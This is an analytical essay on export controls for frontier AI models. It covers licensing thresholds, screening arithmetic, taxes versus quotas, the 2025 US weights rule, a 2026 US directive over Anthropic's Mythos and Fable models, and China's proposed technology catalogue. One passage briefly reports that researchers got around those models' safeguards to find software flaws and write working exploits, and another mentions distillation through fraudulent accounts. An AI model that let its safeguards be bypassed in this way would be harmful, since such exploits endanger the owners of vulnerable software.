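A government first has to define what needs a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (January 2025) covered weights that a company had trained abroad on chips under American export control. It also covered fine-tuned versions (trained a little further) and quantised versions (stored less precisely to save memory). Otherwise an exporter could have escaped the rule by changing the file slightly.

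A threshold determines which models need a licence. The 2025 rule set it at 10^26 computing operations used in training. About 10,000 H200 chips running at 40% of full speed would need nearly ten months to do that many. Officials can check this number fairly easily, but it doesn't measure what a model can do, so a small model trained by distillation may fall far below the threshold and still be dangerous.

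The exporter then applies for a licence, naming the recipient and the intended use. This works for transfers of weights, where there are few buyers and each sale is large, but badly for hosted access with millions of customers, because investigating a student who pays $20 a month would cost too much. A government would probably license whole groups of customers and leave the provider to check who belongs to them.

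Officials also need a presumption, the answer they give when the evidence is unclear. In January 2026, the United States changed its presumption for Nvidia's H200 from denial to a case-by-case decision. An automatic licence is at the opposite extreme from denial, because officials issue it to anyone who files the right form.

An approval can carry conditions. Under the 2025 rule, companies from close allies could receive controlled weights without applying individually, provided they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines and was outside Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes.

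The last step is monitoring. With hosted access, the provider can do much of it, but once a buyer has the weights, officials mostly have to rely on promises and inspections. The 2025 rule warned cloud companies to ask certain foreign customers training a large enough model whether they planned to export it.

### A screening example

Suppose 100 foreign buyers apply for a licence. 95 are legitimate and would each gain 10 from the model, while the other five are harmful and would each cause 500 of damage. Screening costs 1 per application and blocks 90% of the harmful buyers, but also 10% of the legitimate ones.

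Officials then approve an average of 85.5 legitimate buyers, who bring 855 in benefits, and 0.5 harmful buyers, who cause 250 in expected damage. Licensing yields a net benefit of 505 after the screening cost of 100. A ban yields 0, and free access yields a net loss of 1,550 (950 in benefits minus 2,500 in damage).

This assumes that each harmful buyer causes separate damage, which is roughly true of hosted access. With weights, a single harmful recipient could copy the file to the others and cause the full damage of 2,500. The chance that at least one of the five gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, so the expected damage is 1,024. Licensing then yields about −269, which is worse than a ban.

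However, the ban is only slightly better than licensing. Licensing weights would match the ban if screening refused about 93% of harmful applicants, which officials could achieve by being stricter. A hypothetical strict screen refuses 99% of harmful applicants but also half of the legitimate ones.

| Policy | Each harmful buyer causes 500 | Any one harmful buyer causes 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Free access | −1,550 | −1,550 |
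| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Normal screen | 505 | −269 |
| Strict screen | 350 | 252 |

The strict screen is worse than the normal screen for hosted access, because it turns away many good customers to prevent a little more damage. For weights, it is better than both the normal screen and the ban. A government that licenses both should therefore screen buyers of weights more strictly than customers for hosted access.

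When harmful applicants are rare, even a good screen refuses mostly legitimate ones. The normal screen refuses 14 applicants on average, of whom 9.5 are legitimate. Refusing all 14 can still be the right decision, even though it looks unfair, because at these values approving someone is worthwhile only if the chance that they are harmful is below about 2%. That chance is 5% for an unscreened applicant, which justifies a presumption of denial. It is 0.6% for those who pass the screen and 32% for those who fail it.

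Determined applicants will also try again under another name. If the screen catches 90% of harmful applicants on each attempt and they try three times, 27% of them eventually gain access. Licensing hosted access then yields about 78, ignoring the cost of the extra applications, and a fourth attempt lowers this to −105. The Chinese labs that used thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude made far more than four attempts, so a licensing scheme for hosted access would need a reliable way to recognise customers who reapply under another name.

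If the provider of hosted access monitors use and catches a harmful customer halfway through, the expected damage falls from 250 to 125 and licensing yields 630. The provider can't cut off a customer who already has the weights, and legitimate recipients may also leak them. If each legitimate recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file, and a leak causes the full damage, the normal screen yields about −1,120 instead of −269.

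### Where elasticity comes in

The example values each legitimate buyer at 10. If 10 is the price of a copy that costs nothing to make, this value includes only the exporting country's gain. Foreign buyers also gain, and with a linear demand curve their average gain is 5 divided by the elasticity of their demand. The table adds this gain to the result for weights under the normal screen and leaves out leaks by legitimate recipients.

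| Elasticity of foreign demand | Total value per legitimate buyer | Result of licensing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 586 |
| 1 | 15 | 159 |
| 2 | 12.5 | −55 |

Licensing is better than the ban when the elasticity is below about 1.6. A government that cares about its allies therefore has a reason to license weights when foreign buyers have no good substitute, and to ban the transfer when they have one. If a government counted only its exporters' income, it would choose the ban in every row of the table.

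A ban may still prevent harm when ordinary foreign buyers have a good substitute, because a substitute that serves a translation company may be no use to someone building a cyber weapon. If the harmful buyers have a good substitute too, a ban achieves little, and the damage of 500 in the example is too high because they could do much of it anyway.

### What a delay costs

American officials have never run a licensing scheme for AI models long enough to produce an average waiting time. The 2025 weights control never operated, and the directive to Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days. For export licences in general, a 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. Time spent on certain checks, such as a visit to the buyer, may not count towards the 90 days.

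Exporters to China seem to face longer waits. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade digest from the city of Shenzhen, notes that BIS's report on 2025 shows stricter licensing for exports to China. The chip licences that Congress disclosed covered about a quarter of the chips that exporters had asked to sell there. That figure doesn't separate refused applications from pending ones.

A 90-day wait matters more for a frontier model than for a machine tool that a factory will use for twenty years, because the model goes out of date much sooner. Suppose buyers gain from a model only during the five months before an equally good one appears elsewhere, which is how long Mythos Preview's lead on cyber exploits lasted. In the screening example for hosted access, licensing becomes no better than a ban once delay uses up 59% of that period, or almost exactly 90 days. If delay reduces the damage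 from harmful buyers in the same proportion as it reduces buyers' gains, licensing remains better than a ban for delays of up to about four months.

Applicants can also give up while waiting for a licence. A company that waits three months will probably build its software around another model and may not return when the licence arrives. Buyers' response to slow licensing is therefore closer to the high elasticities appropriate for long controls than to the low ones appropriate for short controls.

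In the November 2026 rule on remote computing power, BIS gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. Officials may also take 90 days to decide, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the deadline arrives.

Governments can shorten the queue by reserving full reviews for risky cases. For some less powerful chips, American exporters only have to notify BIS at least 25 days in advance. More staff would also help, but taxpayers would have to pay for them because licence fees are banned.

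### The American control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights under licence by adding entry 4E091 to the US list of export-controlled products. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more and excluded published weights.

The storage condition for allied companies was probably the best part of the design, because better security reduces leaks by legitimate recipients, which checking buyers' intentions can't prevent. In the screening example, these leaks account for nearly half of the expected damage when each legitimate recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file.

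BIS never enforced the weights entry, and it formally rescinded the whole rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that tightened control over chips in foreign data centres. This appears to leave the United States with no general licensing requirement for weights, although officials can still write to an individual company and require it to get a licence.

### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter covering the company's Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make freely. According to Mayer Brown, it followed an American company's warning to senior officials. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

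Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. This included foreign employees in its American offices, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). According to The Next Web (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check customers' nationality as they used them.

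The letter created a licensing requirement based on nationality before anyone had a way to sort applicants by it. A provider usually knows a customer's billing address, but an engineer in Ohio may be a Canadian citizen. Anthropic therefore had no easy way to serve even the American customers whom the government did not want to exclude.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government had started selecting buyers from a list rather than through open applications. Fable 5, which had been on general sale, stayed unavailable.

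On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic again and withdrew the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. He stated that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This ended what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes as an 18-day standoff. Access to Fable returned the next day as part of an agreement with the government, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

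Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government over the directive in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm in the case. No court decided whether the directive was legal.

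The letter had one clear advantage in an emergency: officials could act on a newly discovered weakness within days, without a public consultation or a technical threshold. But it did not cover any other company's model that had the same weakness.

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish them under its temporary heading for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know in advance whether a new model needs a licence.

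### Is remote access an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights don't move. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software in this way is not an export, as long as the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The letter to Anthropic instead treated access through an API as a release of controlled technology.

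One legal ground for the letter is a section of the 2018 act that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when exports might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

Mayer Brown finds problems with both grounds:

- The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter doesn't identify that item. The regulations do mention "models" in their definition of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and can hardly refer to AI.
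- The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia. The letter used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, which had no precedent.
- The Remote Access Security Act now before Congress would give BIS power over remote access. There would be little need for it if BIS already had that power.

The government has a reasonable answer on the facts, if not on the law. A foreign intelligence service that can get a model to write a working exploit has obtained something dangerous from the United States, and it matters little in practice that the weights stayed in Virginia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

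Much of the disagreement is about what crosses the border. If the export is the weights file, remote access exports nothing. If it is the model's answer, only dangerous answers should need a licence, and the provider could filter out many of those. If it is the use of the model's abilities, any company that serves foreign customers might need a licence, and so might one that employs foreign engineers to maintain its servers. The letter can support either of the last two readings, and the last would affect much of the cloud industry.

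On the public record, the critics have the stronger legal case, mainly because BIS's own opinions support them. However, the traditional view lets officials license transfers of weights, where a single mistake can be disastrous, but not hosted access, where licensing works better.

Remote use of computing power raises a similar problem. According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, interest in Congress in restricting such use was growing in January 2026. The rule BIS issued in November avoids part of the dispute by attaching the licence mostly to the chips, which do cross a border. When a model stays on American servers, no equivalent item crosses a border.

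### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers technology for large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The catalogue has two lists. The previous edition, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans all exports of prohibited technologies and allows exports of restricted ones after an official review. Of the 40 proposed additions, including those in biotechnology and solar power, 14 are prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited list includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities is only restricted, presumably because defenders need it too.

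荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a large model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The three conditions apply to different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the second condition, but it ranks in the top ten. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion. Unlike a fixed number, the ranking keeps up with progress, but it makes planning harder for developers because a model could become controlled, or stop being controlled, when a competitor releases a better one.

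A model is also prohibited if it provides a service after training on what China classes as "core data", and restricted if it was trained on the less sensitive "important data". One of the separate tests for agents restricts planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps and successfully complete at least 90% of them.

The proposal does not cover hosted access. The commerce ministry says that developers may offer even a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website without an export licence (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Small versions that run on a user's own device also need no licence. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export. A developer that installs the model on its own cloud service abroad can get an automatic licence.

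| | US weights control, 2025 | US directive, June 2026 | China's proposal, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed, 10^26 operations or more | Mythos and Fable | Any one of several conditions |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence, with an exception for allies | Licence | Licence, sometimes automatic |
| Hosted access | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |
| Outcome | Rescinded without enforcement | Withdrawn after 18 days | Registration in force, final rules pending |

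The proposal also exempts anything that a developer or researcher has already made public, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, whatever their size. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so its developer would need a licence to install it for a foreign bank. Future open releases would need only an automatic licence (财新网, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026).

A Chinese developer that wants to give one foreign bank a private copy of its best model faces a review, but it gets nearly automatic approval to publish the same weights for anyone to download. This is strange if the aim is to prevent misuse, because publication is the free access that yields −1,550 in the screening example.

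The proposal makes more sense as a way to keep companies and their technology under Chinese control. 荣 connects it to Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. A purchase like that would now count as an export because it gives a foreign owner control of the technology. The government has little reason to stop open releases, which have helped Chinese models win users abroad.

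The licence for open releases could still matter later because it gives officials notice before a developer publishes a powerful model, and they could stop issuing it automatically. They have at least considered tighter limits. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

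The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters must now register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, even if the deal was already under way. They must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price, and decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement doesn't require them to wait for approval.

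The ministry says registration will help it gauge demand for these exports (证券时报's *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术*). If exporters fill in the forms honestly, China will have records of what foreign buyers pay for private copies of advanced models, which no published study of demand has had. China also plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, which would keep a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations from covering more and more ordinary models.

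Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the registration requirement remains in force.

### Signs that licensing is failing

Officials can test how well a licensing scheme works by thoroughly investigating a random sample of approved buyers and counting how many should have been refused. In the screening example, only about one approved buyer in 170 is harmful, so a sample of 20 would usually contain none. Officials could also submit applications from fake front companies and count how many are approved. The share of applications refused is a poor measure, because a low share may mean either that harmful buyers stay away or that officials can't recognise them.

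Wrong refusals are harder to notice than wrong approvals, because the news rarely covers a hospital that was refused a model. An official may lose their job for approving a weapons programme, but probably not for refusing ten hospitals. Screening therefore tends to become too strict over time, which is a serious problem for hosted access but may be acceptable for weights. An independent office could review a sample of refusals to see how many were mistakes.

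Waiting times need the same attention, because a licensing scheme works like a ban when the typical wait approaches the time a rival needs to match the model. A rise in withdrawn applications is an early sign of this, especially if the applicants then buy from a foreign developer.

For hosted access, officials should track how many approved customers the provider later cuts off for misuse. A high number would suggest that officials are asking applicants the wrong questions. For weights, the clearest sign of failure is a copy held by someone who never applied. By then it is too late to fix that model's licence, but investigators may be able to identify which recipient leaked it, particularly if the developer gave each one a slightly different file.

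## Choosing an instrument when the harm is uncertain

A government has to set a tax or a quota before it knows how strong foreign demand will be or how much harm the exports will do. If it knew both, the choice would hardly matter, because a tax and a matching quota would lead to the same sales. When it has to guess, a tax lets sales vary and a quota lets the price vary, and one of these is usually worse than the other.

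Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) provides the standard way to compare taxes and quotas. Its main example is air pollution, where the regulator doesn't know what it will cost firms to clean up. For exports, the unknown cost is the value of the trade that a restriction stops.

### Weitzman's formula for exports

Suppose hosted access costs $6 a month to supply, and competing providers sell it at cost plus any tax. The first 60 foreign customers cause no harm, perhaps because providers can watch that many closely. After that, each customer causes 10 cents more harm a month than the one before, so the hundredth causes $4. The government forecasts that 100 customers will buy access at $10 a month. On that forecast, its best policy is a $4 tax or a quota of 100, either of which results in 100 sales at $10.

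Suppose the forecast is wrong, and every customer is willing to pay θ dollars more than expected (or less, if θ is negative). On average θ is zero, and its variance is σ². Let b be the amount the price must fall to sell one more unit, and h the amount by which harm per unit rises with each extra unit.

- Under the quota, sales stay at 100.
- Under the tax, sales change by θ/b.
- The extra trade is worth θ²/(2b), after subtracting supply costs and $4 of harm per unit.
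- Harm above $4 per unit takes away hθ²/(2b²).

The average difference between the tax and the quota is therefore σ²(b − h)/(2b²). The tax is better when b is larger than h, that is, when customers' willingness to pay falls faster than harm per customer rises.

Since b equals P/(eQ), where e is the elasticity of foreign demand, inelastic demand favours the tax and elastic demand favours the quota. With a price of 10, a quantity of 100 and h = 0.1, the tax's advantage is 1.25σ² at an elasticity of 0.5, zero at 1 and −10σ² at 2. The table assumes that demand is equally likely to be $2 stronger or $2 weaker than forecast, so σ² is 4.

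| Elasticity | Best sales if demand is $2 stronger | Sales under the tax | Sales under the quota | Tax's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 107 | 110 | 100 | $5 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 100 | $0 |
| 2 | 113 | 140 | 100 | −$40 |

Sales always change too much under a tax, while a quota keeps them fixed. When demand is elastic, a small forecast error brings in many extra customers under the tax.

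Mitra and Josling's rule for rice also favoured taxes when demand is inelastic, but it used home buyers' elasticity and ignored harm. The comparison here uses foreign buyers' elasticity, and the elasticity at which the better instrument changes depends on h. If h were 0.04, the tax would be better at all three elasticities.

The dollar amounts also depend on how the uncertainty is expressed. A $2 error changes the number of customers by 40 at an elasticity of 2 but by 10 at 0.5. If the forecast could instead be wrong by 20 customers at every elasticity, the tax's advantage would be $20 at an elasticity of 0.5, zero at 1 and −$10 at 2. A government that thought the three elasticities equally likely would then choose the tax, but using the figures in the table it would choose the quota. The sign of the advantage at each elasticity is the same in both cases, so it is more reliable than any average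 across them.

The comparison so far counts foreign buyers' gains as well as the exporting country's. A government that counts only its own country's income should prefer the quota at every elasticity, provided the quota rent stays at home. Average income is the same under the tax and the quota, but sales vary under the tax, which raises average harm because each additional sale does more harm than the last. At an elasticity of 1, the quota is better by $20.

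### What uncertainty about harm changes

The formula doesn't include uncertainty about the harm itself. If every customer turns out to cause $3 more harm than expected, the government has allowed too many sales under either instrument, by the same amount on average. *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) reached the same conclusion for pollution taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights.

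The exception is when harm and demand rise together. Weitzman shows that this favours the quota, because a tax then lets in extra customers when each one is most dangerous. At an elasticity of 0.5, the tax loses its advantage if harm per customer rises by more than 25 cents for every dollar that demand rises. This could easily happen with AI models, because if users discover that a model can write working exploits, demand from criminals and the harm per customer will both go up.

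Harm that jumps at some threshold also favours a quota. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. The equivalent for hosted access might be the number of accounts at which a provider's monitoring breaks down.

The formula assumes straight-line curves and demand errors that shift the whole curve up or down. Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, considered those assumptions unrealistic for pollution and used curves estimated from data instead, but nobody has such curves for AI models.

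A government that can revise its policy quickly needs the formula less. Weitzman points out that the choice of instrument wouldn't matter if officials could adjust it continually and firms responded at once. A cap on hosted access that officials review every month is closer to that ideal than a three-year allocation like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule.

Several countries export models, and each affects how much harm the others' exports do. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each government should still compare its own two slopes if the uncertainty in each jurisdiction is independent of the others. American and Chinese developers sell to many of the same foreign customers, so errors in their demand forecasts are probably correlated, and the result may not apply.

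### Why the formula fails for weights

Most of the harm from exporting model weights may come from the first copy, because its recipient can misuse it or pass it on to everyone else.

In the earlier example, selling copies to 50 foreign buyers is worth a combined $750 to the seller and buyers at an elasticity of 1. Suppose the first copy causes all the expected harm and the other 49 add none. Selling only one copy, to the buyer willing to pay the most, is worth about $20 but causes all the harm. If the government allows that sale, it has no reason to stop the other 49.

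The government's only sensible options are therefore to allow no copies or to let all 50 buyers have one. It should allow all 50 if the expected harm is below $750, and none if the harm is higher.

The formula gives a bad answer here. From the second copy onwards h is zero, so b is larger than h and the tax looks better at every elasticity, even though, as shown earlier, a percentage tax wouldn't change the number of copies. Weitzman warns in a footnote that the usual equivalence of prices and quantities depends on well-behaved curves, and that otherwise some quantities may have no price that produces them.

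Elasticity still affects how much harm would justify a ban, but not by much.

| Elasticity of foreign demand | Value of selling all 50 copies | Chance of a $10,000 disaster that justifies a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,000 | above 10% |
| 1 | $750 | above 7.5% |
| 2 | $625 | above 6.25% |

A fourfold change in elasticity moves the break-even point by a factor of only 1.6, so a better estimate of the danger would improve this decision far more than a better estimate of demand.

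If recipients are trustworthy and the main risk is that each might be hacked, expected harm grows with the number of recipients. The choice is all or nothing only when the first recipient is likely to misuse, share or lose the weights.

### Limits that loosen as evidence arrives

So far we have assumed that the government decides only once. In practice, both the government and the developer will learn more about a model after its release, and the developer will probably learn faster.

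Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study this problem for new technologies in general. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. They make three main assumptions:

- Expansion can't be reversed.
- The firm and the regulator start with the same beliefs, but the firm learns more as it expands.
- For any given belief, the firm wants to expand at least as far as the regulator does.

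The regulator doesn't know how the firm will learn, so it looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case. That policy charges a fixed fee for taking part, adds no further tax as the technology expands, and sets a hard limit.

Before the limit, the firm pays no further tax, so it is free to respond to what it learns. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, because the regulator is more cautious. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As long as no disaster happens, the firm becomes slightly more confident and keeps expanding, although the regulator would stop if it had the same information. Under a tax that rises steadily with expansion but has no limit, this can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

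When the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit as its own evidence changes. In a 2025 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo add that, among the policies with the best worst-case result, this is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later without a binding commitment.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's newer paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows for learning from waiting alone, as when a side effect takes months to appear. The policy that performs best in the worst case is then a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. Slower growth also gives people time to reduce the harm, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

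For hosted access, this could mean letting 50 foreign organisations use a new model in the first month and doubling the number each month if tests and monitoring find no serious misuse. After five months, 1,600 organisations would have access. If officials discovered a dangerous ability after two months, only 200 would have it. Officials need their own tests before raising the cap and shouldn't rely on a month without an incident, since rare disasters usually don't happen in any given month.

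Koh and Sanguanmoo concede that worst-case reasoning is often a poor guide to policy, but they think it suits risky technologies. Their assumption that expansion is permanent is also too strict for hosted access, where a provider can close accounts. A government could reasonably set its first cap somewhat higher than their model implies.

For weights, the assumption is accurate, but a gradual cap is of little use if the first copy brings most of the harm. The government can instead gradually collect evidence before that copy leaves. Suppose again that selling 50 copies is worth $750, and that there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous enough to cause $10,000 of harm. Releasing it now gains $250 on average, so full release is better than a permanent ban. Now suppose a month of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay reduces the sales value by a tenth,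 to $675. Waiting is then worth $641 on average, because the government avoids the harm and still has a 95% chance of gaining the $675. Waiting is worth $408 even if the test catches only half of dangerous models.

### Mixing a tax with a quota

A government can also combine a price with a quantity limit. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes this for a regulator who is unsure about clean-up costs and expects harm per unit to rise with pollution. Firms trade a fixed number of licences. A firm that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a fee, and a firm with unused licences receives a payment. The combination does at least as well as a pure tax or a pure quota, because the regulator can reproduce either by choosing the fee and the payment.

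In the hosted-access example with an elasticity of 1, the government could issue 100 export licences, sell more at $5 each and buy back unused ones at $3. If demand is $2 stronger than forecast, providers buy ten extra licences and sales rise to 110. If it is $2 weaker, they return ten and sales fall to 90. Each is the best quantity for that level of demand, and the scheme does $10 better on average than the tax or the quota alone. With more than two possible levels of demand, it would be less exact but still useful.

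Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) observe in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* that governments rarely use the elaborate schemes theorists have designed for such problems. They study simpler price schedules and find that the best one is steeper when the regulator is less sure about costs overall and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can see. For hosted access, the equivalent would be a charge per token that increases with volume, which would fall mainly on distillers and other heavy users.

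In the United States, selling extra export licences would conflict with the ban on licence fees. A mixed scheme also has no benefit for model weights if the best policy is to allow either no copies or all of them.

### Trade policy for dual-use goods

Weitzman's harm slope does not distinguish between customers, but much of the concern about frontier models involves foreign militaries. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) works out the best export tax on a good that both households and armies buy.

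In their basic model, the governments of two countries set their trade taxes and military spending at the same time. Each cares about its own consumers and the strength of its military relative to the other's. Demand is known, so the model lacks the uncertainty in Weitzman's problem. The best export tax, as a share of the price the foreign buyer pays, is (1 + ms)/e, where s is the share of sales that goes to the foreign military and m is home military spending divided by foreign military spending.

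Without the military term, the formula is the usual 1/e for a large exporter. If the two countries spend equally on defence and a fifth of sales go to the foreign military, the best tax at an elasticity of 2 rises from 50% to 60% of the price. At an elasticity of 1, the formula gives 120%, which is impossible, so the government would have to keep raising the tax until buyers became more responsive. The 1/e part again assumes that exporters aren't already charging a monopoly price.

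A fuller version accounts for exports that come back inside other products. Alekseev and Lin use American chips as an example. They suppose that about 20 cents of each dollar of chips sold to China reaches the Chinese military and about 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. A tax on the chips then also hurts American buyers, so the best tax is lower.

If the government can choose only between a ban and free trade, Alekseev and Lin expect it to choose the ban when the best tax would be high enough. Inelastic demand therefore makes a ban more likely in their model, although foreign buyers then lose more from it. Cutting off a product does more for security when a foreign army can't replace it. An elasticity estimate alone can't show whether the security gain or the buyers' loss is larger.

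Their measure of a good's military use provides some evidence that governments already consider substitutes. It combines the military's share of sales, including indirect sales, with the elasticity of import demand. A product with the lowest score has a 5% chance of being on the EU's 2018 dual-use list, compared with 50% for a product with the highest score. The measure predicts the list much better than the military's share of sales alone.

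Two further results matter for AI controls. American export policy is much more powerful in their simulated conflict with China when allies join in, and shipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy.

The model fits chips and hosted access better than weights. It assumes that a military gets more strength from each extra unit it buys, while one copy of an AI model can serve an entire army. It also assumes that a higher price makes the military buy less, which is doubtful for AI models.

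### One model, three transactions

Suppose an American developer has a closed frontier model that is good at general work and unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Foreign customers might want a copy of the weights, ordinary hosted access, or hosted access with the cyber safeguards relaxed. The evidence suggests a different policy for each.

| Transaction | How the harm arises | Elasticities to test | Instrument |
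|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent to a foreign-controlled server | Mostly with the first copy, and permanently | 0.5 to 1 | Ban, with strict licences as a rare exception |
| General hosted access | Gradually, except for a few heavy users | 0.5 to 2 | No overall limit, but a ceiling for each customer |
| Hosted access to advanced cyber capabilities | Steeply, from a few determined users | 0.5 at first, up to 2 as rivals catch up | Licences, with a cap that grows in steps |

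For weights on a foreign-controlled server, a ban is the best default while the model is new. This choice barely depends on the demand elasticities, which are low because the weights may be a small part of a buyer's total costs. A strict licence can be better than a ban if officials can recognise nearly all harmful recipients, as the earlier screening example showed, and if the recipient's security is as good as the developer's.

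The strongest reason to lift the ban would be an open-weight model that performs as well as the American model on the same dangerous tasks. Another copy of the American model would then add little harm, and full release could be worthwhile. Months of testing that found no serious danger would also be a reason to lift the ban. Evidence that recipients' servers are easy to break into would be a reason to stop granting exceptions.

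**General hosted access.** Most foreign customers write code, translate documents or answer questions from their own clients. If an ordinary customer causes about 5 cents of harm a month, and the thousandth customer causes no more harm than the first, h is zero and a tax beats a quota at every test elasticity. But the right tax would be 5 cents on a $10 subscription, which is hardly worth collecting, so it makes more sense to leave ordinary use unrestricted.

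The heavy users are different, and governments often don't know who they are. In *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, Kang (2026) considers a regulator who knows the average harm per unit and the pattern of demand, but not which buyers cause the harm. Kang allows any price schedule and looks for the one with the best worst-case result. It is a ceiling on how much each buyer may have, like the American limit on how much pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, one person may buy in a month. A tax would do badly if the harmful buyers were the most willing to pay.

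Such a ceiling would restrict distillation only if it applied per real company rather than per account. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Providers would therefore have to verify who is behind an account before allowing heavy use.

Tokens are probably a better unit for the ceiling than computing power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this argument about taxes, because if a model becomes twice as efficient, the same answer takes half the computing power but the same number of tokens.

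An overall quota would be better if misuse started growing much faster than use. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 2, the quota becomes the better choice once each extra customer adds more than 5 cents to the harm per customer. A tax would be better if harm per customer turned out to be large but steady. Good evidence that distilled models acquire dangerous abilities would justify lower ceilings.

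**Hosted access to advanced cyber capabilities.** An elasticity of 0.5 would usually favour a tax, but the other conditions for a tax are not met here. One skilled attacker can do more damage than thousands of ordinary users, so harm may rise steeply with each customer who is wrongly given access. The most dangerous customers will also pay the most, so a tax would deter them least.

The harm can arrive quickly too. MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* explains that states at war restrict goods according to how soon an enemy can turn them into military strength. In the First World War, Britain at first allowed exports of cotton, jute and steel to Germany because it expected the war to end before they could help the German army. An attacker, by contrast, can use a working exploit the same day.

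Officials should therefore license customers individually, starting with organisations that defend important systems, and license more as evidence comes in. This keeps some of the benefit, because foreign defenders need the model to repair their own software. The provider can also withdraw access, though it can't take back an exploit that a customer has already saved.

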